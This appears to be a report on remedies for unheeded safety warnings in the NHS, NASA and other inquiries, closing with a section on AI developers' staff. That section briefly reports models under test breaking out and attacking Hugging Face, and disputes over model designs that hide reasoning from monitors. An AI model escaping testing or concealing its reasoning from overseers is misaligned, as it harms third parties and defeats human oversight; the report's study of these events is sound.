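| Duty of candour | Mid Staffordshire: a legal duty to tell patients or families about serious harm. Thirlwall: a personal duty on every NHS manager. |
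| Board oversight | Thirlwall: boards monitor all deaths of babies and children, with a set route for worrying data to reach senior managers. |
| Feedback | Mid Staffordshire: staff hear what happened after their report, or why nothing did. |
| Independent technical authority | Columbia: engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule set requirements and approve exceptions. |

NASA's technical authority differs from the other measures because its members can refuse an exception. A guardian can take a nurse's concern to the board, but the board may still decide that the hospital's reputation matters more. Kroll and colleagues argue, in discussing Silicon Valley Bank, that an organisation should agree in advance which concerns will be decisive. Their argument supports a remedy like NASA's. Thirlwall's protocol similarly removes a hospital manager's choice about whether to respond to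 one very serious kind of concern.

It would be hard to give every safety concern that much force. Engineers can write down how much wing damage is acceptable before a flight, but a hospital can't list in advance everything that could go wrong on a ward. If every concern stopped all work, staff would probably come under pressure not to raise any.

A duty of candour applies after harm, so it does little to address near misses or a pharmacist's concern that two boxes look too alike. It could even conflict with open reporting if staff feared that an honest account would go straight to a grieving family and its lawyers. But it would have made it much harder for Stafford's legal department to withhold the consultant's report. Mondaq reports Thirlwall's view that NHS organisations have treated candour as a way to defend themselves rather than to involve families. At Chester, parents learned from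 the press that the death rate had risen.

Feedback may be the cheapest of these measures, and the earlier evidence on futility suggests it matters a great deal, yet it rarely gets much attention. The British government is now consulting on a legal duty for public employers, and private ones with at least 50 staff, to follow up whistleblowers' disclosures (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime*, 2026). Employers would have to assess whether a disclosure had merit and decide what to do, though not investigate every one formally. One version, based on Irish law, would also set deadlines for telling the whistleblower about progress. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

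Many inquiry recommendations never take effect. In *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*, the Thirlwall Inquiry announced a review of what had happened to earlier health inquiries' recommendations, and Mondaq reports that Thirlwall found most had not been implemented. She wants the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to check on progress in future. The government plans a single tracker for recommendations from major maternity and neonatal inquiries, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations*.

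A tracker would show whether an organisation had adopted a recommendation, but not whether the recommendation was a good one. In its closing submission to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) pointed to many cases in which governments had accepted recommendations without getting the change they expected. The department had an interest in arguing this because it was answering criticism of its own record. Still, an inquiry usually disbands after it reports, so its members are not there to notice if a remedy fails.

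### Should managers be punished for suppressing concerns?

The inquiries agree that leaders should listen, but disagree on what should happen to leaders who don't. The Columbia board was wary of blaming individuals. It argued that investigators often identify the part that broke and the person closest to it, and the organisation then repairs the part, replaces or retrains the person, and changes nothing else. A new manager in Linda Ham's job would have faced the same launch schedule and the same history of harmless foam strikes.

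Francis was much more willing to punish. In 2013 he recommended making it a crime for a health professional or director to knowingly obstruct the duty of candour, or to deliberately mislead a patient or relative about an incident. He also recommended making it a crime to lie to a regulator and requiring directors to meet a "fit and proper person" test. Two years later, in the Freedom to Speak Up Review, he added that people who victimise whistleblowers should be held to account.

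After the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, the British government asked Donald Berwick, an American doctor, to advise on safety. In *A promise to learn* (2013), he and his colleagues took a more cautious view, arguing that criminal penalties should be extremely rare and mainly deter wilful or reckless neglect. They worried that fear would make the NHS less safe.

The Coast Guard's investigators went further than any of these inquiries by faulting an individual. They concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths of the four others on board, and said they would have recommended referring him to federal prosecutors if he had survived.

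The main penalty Thirlwall recommends is a system to bar unfit NHS managers from working as managers, to be in place by September 2027. She also recommends writing a duty of candour into managers' contracts. Doctors and nurses can already lose their licence, but a manager without a clinical licence may leave one trust under suspicion and find a job at another. The department describes the government's plan as a barring scheme for senior leaders, which may be narrower than the scheme for all managers that Mondaq sets out.

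*Has The NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, interprets Thirlwall's report as a warning that parts of the NHS have become so anxious to avoid blame that they no longer hold anyone accountable. It acknowledges that just culture was never meant to protect misconduct. Chester is an odd example of too little blame, because the consultants who spoke up there ended up apologising.

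Punishing a manager who suppresses a warning doesn't conflict with just culture the way punishing a nurse for a slip does. A manager who expects punishment for ignoring a nurse's report has a reason to act on it. But managers also report upwards, and one who realises too late that she misjudged a warning may hide her mistake. She might also avoid putting anything in writing, or send every complaint to the police to protect herself.

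Francis's proposed offences avoid much of this problem because they apply to people who knew they were deceiving or obstructing someone. Marx draws a similar line. A director who lies to a regulator, like Marx's technologist who forged a colleague's initials, can hardly claim to have made an honest mistake. A penalty for failing to act on a concern is riskier, because someone who already knows the outcome would have to judge how serious the concern should have seemed at the time.

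### The warnings that inquiries never see

People who judge a decision after a disaster are prone to hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups of volunteers the same information about a city's flood risk. They asked one group whether the city should pay for a precaution, and 24 percent said it should. They told the other group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of that group judged the city negligent.

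Francis was aware of the danger of hindsight. He criticised managers who had a piece of information but gave it too little weight more than those who lacked it. This is sensible, but hindsight also affects how much weight we think a fact deserved. A high death rate on a ward looks more sinister after a murder trial than it did when chance, sicker patients and poor staffing were all possible explanations.

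A more basic problem is that governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries rarely study false warnings or true ones that managers handled well.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Over some years, hospital staff raise 500 suspicions that a colleague is deliberately harming patients, and 5 of these are true. Managers act at once on 400, including 4 of the true ones, and stop the harm in those 4 cases. They wait for proof on the other 100. One of those is true, several patients die, and a judge holds an inquiry. She finds that the managers received a clear warning and did nothing, and recommends that managers always act at once.

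She may be right, but she hasn't seen the cases in which managers waited and the delay spared an innocent person an investigation. If there were 99 such cases for every killer, her rule would have led hospitals to act against 99 more innocent people to stop one more killer. Many people would accept this if acting meant a few weeks of other duties on full pay, but they might not if it usually ended a career. An inquiry into one disaster can't establish how many such cases there are or what happens to the people accused.

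Investigators can partly correct for this by looking at cases that did not end in disaster. The Columbia board could do this because NASA had records of earlier, harmless foam strikes. Those strikes help to explain why sensible managers made the decision they did, although they don't make it right. The Freedom to Speak Up Review and the Boeing panel used surveys and interviews, which can include warnings that were not followed by a disaster, but neither could check whether most of the concerns were correct.

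The uncertainty is greatest in the Letby case. The courts have dismissed her attempts to appeal, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is examining her convictions. It can send the case back to the appeal courts if it finds a "real possibility" that they would not uphold the convictions (The Irish Times, *Lucy Letby report*, 2026). The Irish Times opinion article *What if Lucy Letby never killed a baby?* (2026) objects that Thirlwall never asked whether there had been any crimes. Letby's lawyers and others had urged Thirlwall to delay her report.

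If Letby's convictions are overturned, some of Thirlwall's most serious conclusions will no longer hold. According to LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved*, Thirlwall found that earlier action could have prevented three deaths. That can't be true in the way she meant if nobody killed the babies. The consultants' suspicion would then have been a sincere but mistaken warning that harmed Letby.

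Other findings would still hold if Letby were innocent. Whatever the cause, the hospital's board should have known that more babies were dying, and parents should not have had to learn about it from the press. Earlier action might still have saved lives if it had uncovered poor care. It could even be right to require managers to investigate suspicions they don't believe, because an early and careful investigation might have either cleared Letby or helped to convict her. But the case for moving her off the ward at once, on suspicion alone, would be weaker than it looks in a report that assumes she is guilty.

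## Do the recommended remedies work?

A remedy can change how staff feel about speaking up, how much they report, or how many people are harmed. Harm matters most, but it is hard to measure, and many evaluations cover only attitudes. England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom Robert Francis proposed in 2015, are a useful test case because every NHS trust has had one for years and there are national figures on their work.

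### What guardians do

Staff can go to a guardian in confidence when they can't or won't raise a concern with their manager. Suppose a nurse has twice told her manager that the ward has too few staff at night and got no answer. The guardian would thank her, ask someone senior for a response and make sure she hears it. The guardian can also warn the trust's leaders that staff there find it hard to speak up, but has no power to hire another nurse.

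The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025 – March 2026* (2026) counts 1,519 guardians in 820 organisations, up from about 200 in 2017. The Office trained and supported them. Guardians received 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. The increase could reflect more trust, more problems or more guardians. It may have ended, because guardians received 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost exactly as many as in the same months of 2024.

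Only 17 percent of these cases involved patient safety or quality. Inappropriate attitudes and behaviour featured in 42 percent, staff safety or wellbeing in 39 percent, and bullying and harassment in 18 percent, though a case can have more than one theme. A guardian who gets a bully removed from a ward may well protect patients too, since frightened staff are less likely to question a mistake. But guardians heard about only 3,083 patient safety cases across England in those six months, so they can't replace ordinary incident reporting.

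Guardians do hear some things that staff would not report on an incident form. One ambulance worker had told colleagues parts of what happened, but disclosed a sexual assault in full only to the guardian, whom the worker trusted to be independent and keep it confidential.

### How many people suffer for speaking up?

In 475 of the 18,113 cases, or 2.6 percent, there was some sign that the person had suffered for speaking up. This is much lower than the 30 percent of hospital staff in Francis's survey who had raised a concern and felt unsafe afterwards, but the figures measure different things, because someone can feel unsafe without having been punished.

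The 2.6 percent could also be too low. A manager may wait until the guardian has closed the case before retaliating with a bad appraisal. Another 12 percent of cases were anonymous, which makes it hard to find out what happened to the people who raised them. Retaliation can also be difficult to recognise. Temporary workers told the National Guardian's Office that they feared losing future shifts, and a hospital doesn't have to give a reason for not offering one.

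On the other hand, some of the 475 may have gone to a guardian because their employer had already punished them for speaking up elsewhere, so the figure does not measure the risk of being punished for going to a guardian.

Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. Of the 5,304 who gave feedback in those six months, 74 percent said yes. That is encouraging, but the number of replies was less than a third of the number of cases, and people who regretted speaking up may have been less willing to answer.

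### Time, authority and independence

The main independent evaluation is Jones, Maben and colleagues' *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’* (2022). They interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, then observed the role and conducted 116 more interviews in six trusts. Jones and colleagues found that trusts, which had received only broad guidance on the role, had set it up and resourced it very differently. A guardian in one trust might have protected time for the work, while another had to fit it around a different job.

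These differences seem to have lasted. Almost nine years after guardians were introduced, a consultant at James and West studied them for a master's degree and found similar inconsistencies, including wide differences in pay and seniority. In the year to March 2026, the National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls from guardians. In about 68, the guardians wanted help with the role itself, often because their leaders gave them too little support or time. Turnover is also high. The Office trained 456 new guardians in the same year, equal to 30 percent of the total.

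A guardian's access to the chief executive helps much less when the chief executive is part of the problem. Guardians also usually work for the organisation they may need to challenge, and it decides how many hours they get. If an outside body paid them, they would be more independent, but they might know less about the hospital and find it harder to get a quick answer from a ward manager.

Guardians can reach more staff if they have helpers. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has 16 "champions" from clinical, administrative and facilities teams, who direct colleagues to the guardian. Its guardians say that doctors now speak up more often and that porters have raised problems nobody had heard before. The trust's account has no comparison group, but a porter may well find it easier to approach another member of the facilities team than a senior nurse.

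The evaluation by Jones and colleagues can explain why the guardian role works better in some places than others, but it can't show how many people would have stayed silent without a guardian or how many patients were safer because of one.

### The staff survey

Every year, the NHS Staff Survey (2026) includes questions about speaking up. In autumn 2025, 751,088 people at all 206 trusts replied, 49 percent of those invited. The table shows the percentage who agreed with the same four statements each year.

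| Statement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 59.5 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| I am confident my organisation would address that concern | 49.8 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 47.6 |

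All four were at a five-year low in 2025. The falls are small, except that the first two dropped about three points between 2021 and 2022. Fewer than half of staff expect their organisation to deal with a concern they raise, which suggests that a sense that speaking up is futile is still a serious barrier, even among people who feel safe.

The gap between feeling safe to raise concerns and expecting action is large but has hardly widened since 2021, although the National Guardian's Office describes it as a "widening action gap". For unsafe clinical practice, the gap was 15.6 points in 2021, 14.7 in 2024 and 15.6 again in 2025. For concerns in general, it grew from 12.3 points in 2021 to 12.7 in 2025.

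None of this shows that guardians failed. They were already in place by 2021, so the figures don't cover any period before them, and every trust had to have one, so there are no trusts without guardians to compare with. Confidence might have fallen further without them, or they might have made no difference.

Many other things changed in those years. The pandemic receded, staff went on strike over pay, and the trial of Lucy Letby drew national attention to doctors whose warnings had gone unheeded. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of staff who felt safe to speak up about anything rose from 51.4 to 54.5 percent in ambulance trusts, against the trend in other trusts. In general hospital trusts, it fell from 60.9 to 59.0 percent. Both types of trust had guardians throughout, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

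We also shouldn't expect guardians to have much direct effect on national survey results. They received about 38,000 cases in 2024/25, and the survey went to 1.5 million people. Even if every case came from a different person at an NHS trust, only 1 in 40 staff would have used a guardian that year. To move the national figures by several points, guardians would have to change how managers treat staff who don't use them.

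A better test would have been to introduce guardians in a random half of trusts first and compare the two halves a year later. It is too late for that now, but the NHS could still give guardians in randomly chosen trusts two extra days a week and see whether confidence rises there.

### Why the National Guardian's Office closed

The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, though the guardians remain. Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS leader, had recommended the closure in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025). She argued that the Office duplicated work that trusts and other bodies now did. She also thought that being part of the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, made it too distant from the people it was meant to support. She believed that giving trusts the responsibility should make staff voice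 more prominent and produce quicker responses.

She complained more broadly that every NHS scandal tends to create a new organisation. She counted about 40 with a formal role in the quality of care, and estimated that the newer safety bodies together cost at least £60 million a year and had brought relatively small improvements. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, accepted the argument. He said in a statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the voices of patients and staff should not be "kept at arm's length".

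NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out what happened to the Office's work:

- NHS England now supports guardians and their networks, answers enquiries and hosts their initial training. Annual refresher training, which used to be compulsory, becomes optional if it continues at all.
- Trusts publish their own guardians' contact details, in place of a national register, and are responsible for any further training. The Care Quality Commission checks these arrangements when it inspects a trust's leadership.
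- NHS England collects figures on cases from trusts and regional health boards. It has paused national collection from GP practices and private providers for 2026/27.
- The Office's reviews of particular groups, such as temporary and overseas-trained workers, have stopped. NHS England reports that people liked the idea of these reviews, but that many felt they had not had the intended effect.

Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, objects that trusts with a bad culture will face less outside scrutiny under this system, though those with a good one will manage. Inspections are infrequent, so a hospital could neglect its guardian for a long time before anyone noticed. The charity also doubts that NHS England can credibly analyse failures in the service it runs. HSJ (2026), a health trade journal, reported that experts had warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. Jeremy Hunt, a former health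 secretary who set up many of the bodies Dash reviewed, accepted the need to simplify, but noted in his *Patient Safety Watch Newsletter* that people were worried about losing the National Guardian.

"Duplication" is a weak reason for closing the Office, although its defenders have little evidence that it made care safer. If a guardian's chief executive won't give her enough time, making her trust responsible for supporting her does not solve the problem. Some of those NHS England consulted welcomed the extra authority it would bring to supporting guardians, but others worried that guardians would hesitate to take their problems to a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep this support separate from its handling of whistleblowers' disclosures, but it is being absorbed into the Department of Health and Social Care, so the arrangement may not last. Thirlwall's proposal to give the national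 guardian's work to the health ombudsman would put it outside the NHS again.

It is too early to measure the effect of the closure. The 2025 staff survey took place after the government announced the closure but before it happened.

### Training people to speak up

Some of the best evidence on any remedy comes from surgery. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, studied 108 American veterans' hospitals. At 74 of them, surgical teams had learned to challenge each other over risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations. Annual deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent at these hospitals and by 7 percent at the 34 where teams had not yet been trained.

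This is rare evidence of less harm, but it has two weaknesses. The trained hospitals began with a higher death rate than the untrained ones, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the larger fall could be a return to normal after a bad period. The programme also combined several measures, and the checklists might have saved lives even if staff had become no more willing to speak up.

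*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), by Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of training in speaking up, without other measures. In the trial, 71 practising anaesthetists went through a simulated operation in which they had reasons to challenge colleagues, some after a workshop on speaking up and the others before it. Those who had already had the workshop did not speak up noticeably more. The trial was small and could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that knowing what to say isn't enough. A briefing gives a junior doctor a moment when the whole team expects questions, and this may matter more than a course she took months ago.

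### Simpler forms and feedback

*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2007) compared 20 hospital units in South Australia. Ten received a package of staff education, easier ways to report, and better feedback, while the other ten carried on as before. On inpatient wards, reporting increased by about 60 more reports per 10,000 patient-days with the package than without it, which would be about 66 extra reports a year for a full 30-bed ward. Emergency departments gained about 40 reports per 10,000 visits.

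The units were not chosen at random, and the study does not show whether the education, the easier reporting or the feedback had the most effect. It also measured reports, not harm. Still, its comparison group makes it more convincing than most studies of reporting, which only count reports before and after a change. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a Cochrane review by Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012), found only four studies good enough to include and could not recommend any method based on them.

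Organisations could give more feedback on reports. According to Patient Safety Learning's analysis of the 2025 NHS staff survey, 86 percent of staff said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 39 percent did not agree that they heard about the changes made in response. Feedback is also worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to more reports, because a nurse who hears that a pump is faulty can avoid using it.

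Software may make forms easier, but it needs the same kind of test. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* (Putri, Rachmawaty and Jafar, 2026) describes an Indonesian system that lets nurses dictate a report. A language model then tidies the account, suggests a category and checks whether the sequence of events is complete. Six experts rated the system relevant and 17 likely users found it clear. The next step is a usability test, and nobody yet knows whether nurses would report more with it.

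### Leaders who invite dissent

A leader can invite dissent by asking a quiet member of the team what worries them and thanking them for the answer. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns. Staff in higher-status professions, such as doctors, generally felt safer speaking up than those in lower-status ones, but the difference was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated others' contributions. Units with more psychological safety were also more engaged in improving care.

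The study measured attitudes and involvement in improvement work at a single point in time, so it can't show that inviting dissent caused either. Perhaps confident, outspoken teams make their leaders more open. The study also did not measure incident reports or harm to babies. But inviting dissent takes almost no time or money, and it addresses the habit of deferring to rank, which a better reporting form would not change. The main risk is that a leader asks for concerns and then ignores them, which could leave people more cynical than if nobody had asked.

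### Anonymous lines and financial rewards

The evidence on telephone and online hotlines comes mostly from business. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch examined reports to internal hotlines at several hundred American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements, perhaps because managers fixed problems before they got worse. But companies that encourage reports may also be better run in other ways. The study also provides little evidence about anonymity, because many people who use a hotline give their name.

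Rewards have mainly been used against fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. This is especially relevant to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds it studied at large health care companies, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. The rewards plausibly explain much of this difference, though health care differs from other industries in many ways.

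Rewards can apply to safety too. In 2021 the American road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported faults in the company's engines. A large payment makes sense for someone who risks a career to expose a serious danger that a company is hiding, but payment would be a poor way to collect reports of near misses. If a hospital paid £20 per report, it would probably receive many trivial reports, and some staff might wait for a mistake to happen instead of preventing it.

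### Can investigators cope with more reports?

A remedy that increases reporting could make safety worse if investigators are already overwhelmed. Louch and colleagues quote a complaint that English health services "collect too much and do too little". Writing reports also takes time away from patients. WHO describes a hospital in the English Midlands with 30,000 reports a year. If each takes ten minutes to write, staff spend 5,000 hours a year on them.

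The hospital could read all 30,000 reports, but it could not fully investigate them all. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If a full investigation took 50 hours, the hospital would need more than 900 investigators.

The usual answer is triage, which means reading every report briefly and investigating only some. One NHS endoscopy department in Louch and colleagues' review triaged 73 incidents. It gave 6 a full investigation, 12 a shorter one and 2 a structured review by a clinician, and left the other 53 to the head of endoscopy. Louch and colleagues report that this made it easier to investigate, learn and tell patients promptly what had happened. Dash's review estimates that trusts across the NHS carry out up to 3,000 full safety investigations a year and about 15,000 lighter responses.

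Hospitals can also study a random sample of the minor reports more closely. Suppose 29,000 of the 30,000 reports are minor, and 5 percent of these involve confusing labels. A sample of 600 would contain about 30 such reports, and the hospital could be fairly sure that the true share was between 3 and 7 percent. That is accurate enough to decide whether labels deserve attention.

But a sample is very likely to miss a rare problem. If only 5 of the 29,000 reports mention a dangerous fault in a new pump, there is about a 10 percent chance that a sample of 600 includes any of them. Somebody still has to read every report, or at least search them all for anything unusual, before deciding which to leave aside. Triage can also go wrong if the reader judges a report only by how much harm it describes, because a near miss with a new pump may matter more than a fall that broke someone's wrist.

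This answers most of the objection about volume but makes feedback harder. If a hospital fully investigates 100 of its 30,000 reports, nearly everyone who files one will need some other sign that reporting is worthwhile. The hospital could reply briefly that it has received 40 similar reports this year and is reviewing them together. At three minutes each, replies to all 30,000 reports would take another 1,500 hours, or almost one more full-time job. A hospital that doesn't have the staff time for this would do better to ask for fewer kinds of report than to invite all of them and leave most unanswered.

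## What keeps staff at AI developers from raising safety concerns?

Engineers at AI developers stay silent for many of the same reasons as nurses and pilots. They may be afraid of their boss, short of time, or convinced that nothing will change. At OpenAI, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, the executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Some months later, in July 2026, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

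These two employees did speak up, so their own fear can't explain why the problem continued. But a colleague who heard about the reply would have had good reason to think another warning would be futile. That could happen at any company with a launch date. Some other barriers are probably higher at AI developers than at hospitals or airlines.

### Shares, secrets and rivals

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, which they receive over several years. An engineer who is dismissed with, say, $1.5 million of shares still to come loses those as well as her salary. If she warns the public about the company's models, the shares she already owns may also fall in value. But wealth can also make people bolder, because an engineer who has sold enough shares can afford to lose her job. This may become more common at Anthropic, whose shares now trade on the stock market, according to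 IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Developers also have good reasons to keep secrets. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that staff had warned managers and the board that foreign governments might get hold of the company's code. But an engineer who thinks a model's design makes it dangerous can hardly explain why without describing the design, whereas a pharmacist who worries that two boxes look alike can show them to others without revealing a secret. If the engineer tells someone outside the company, her message may be both a safety warning and a breach of her contract.

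Many AI risks break no law, so employees who worry about them have no legal violation to report. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, describe in a letter to OpenAI how Microsoft first denied this and then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. That employee could name a procedure that the companies had skipped, which isn't possible for someone whose concern is that the procedure itself is too weak.

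Staff at AI developers may not raise a safety concern if they believe they need solid data first. Everyone on a hospital ward can agree that giving a patient the wrong drug was a mistake, but AI researchers often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and there may have been no accident to settle the question. One dispute at OpenAI is over models that write down less of their reasoning, which makes them harder to check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Yet he called a news story about OpenAI's own use of such a technique "confused". A researcher who thinks Pachocki is underestimating the danger can't prove it in advance.

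Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble could run out of places to work. But well-known people seem to have choices. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its work on making models behave as intended, left for Anthropic in 2024. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, later joined the start-up Thinking Machines. A junior engineer whom OpenAI has accused of leaking might find it much harder to move.

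Competition gives managers a reason to hurry and can lead engineers to excuse the hurry. An engineer who believes that a less careful rival will release a similar model next month may see a delay at her own company as pointless or even harmful. Still, developers sometimes drop a launch over safety concerns, as OpenAI did in late September 2026 with a planned model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

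### The promise not to criticise OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

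Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement, released most former staff from their promise and confirmed that people who hadn't signed would keep their shares too. Until then, people who had signed couldn't know that OpenAI wouldn't carry out its threat to take back their shares, and some presumably kept quiet as a result.

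Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said he had been disagreeing with its leaders about priorities for quite some time.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes. They asked AI companies to:

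- stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegally restrictive (Press Herald (2024)). Five senators then asked OpenAI how its staff could raise concerns. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisals, and asked whether it did the same for its own staff.

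### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three say they had warned colleagues about new designs that would make it harder to monitor AI models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see.

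Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, another nonprofit, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. The Journal reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate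 meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside investigators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

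The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. In an open letter on 8 October, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time and did not believe they had exceeded their mandates when dealing with outsiders. They also denied being the source for The Information (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

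Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he heard that he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and says she reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch wrote this opinion article with two co-authors who are also critical of OpenAI. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. This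 is hard to reconcile with Wang's account, unless OpenAI objected to something else she did or she misunderstood what it told her.

### What outsiders can and can't know

Both sides agree that the three had raised safety concerns, and in its statement OpenAI praised their willingness to "speak up and challenge ideas". OpenAI also agrees with them that people should remain able to monitor frontier models. It hasn't publicly explained what information they mishandled or how, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

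Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the researchers broke the rules. Even OpenAI may not know what the missing messages contained, and the researchers may have no way to prove that the messages were harmless.

Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken people for the same conduct, which matters most in deciding whether this was retaliation. To help answer this, OpenAI could apply hospitals' substitution test by finding out how many other researchers who dealt with outside experts had used Signal with disappearing messages. Korbak calls this a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right and half of his colleagues did it, OpenAI either hadn't made its rule clear or had enforced it selectively. But the test would cover only the use of Signal, and OpenAI says it found other violations.

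All three worked on safety, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem, because people who deal with outside safety groups have more opportunities to break a rule on sensitive information than colleagues who don't. A leak investigation would therefore tend to catch them even if managers didn't mind their opinions. But such an investigation would also have been convenient for a company that wanted to get rid of its critics. Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

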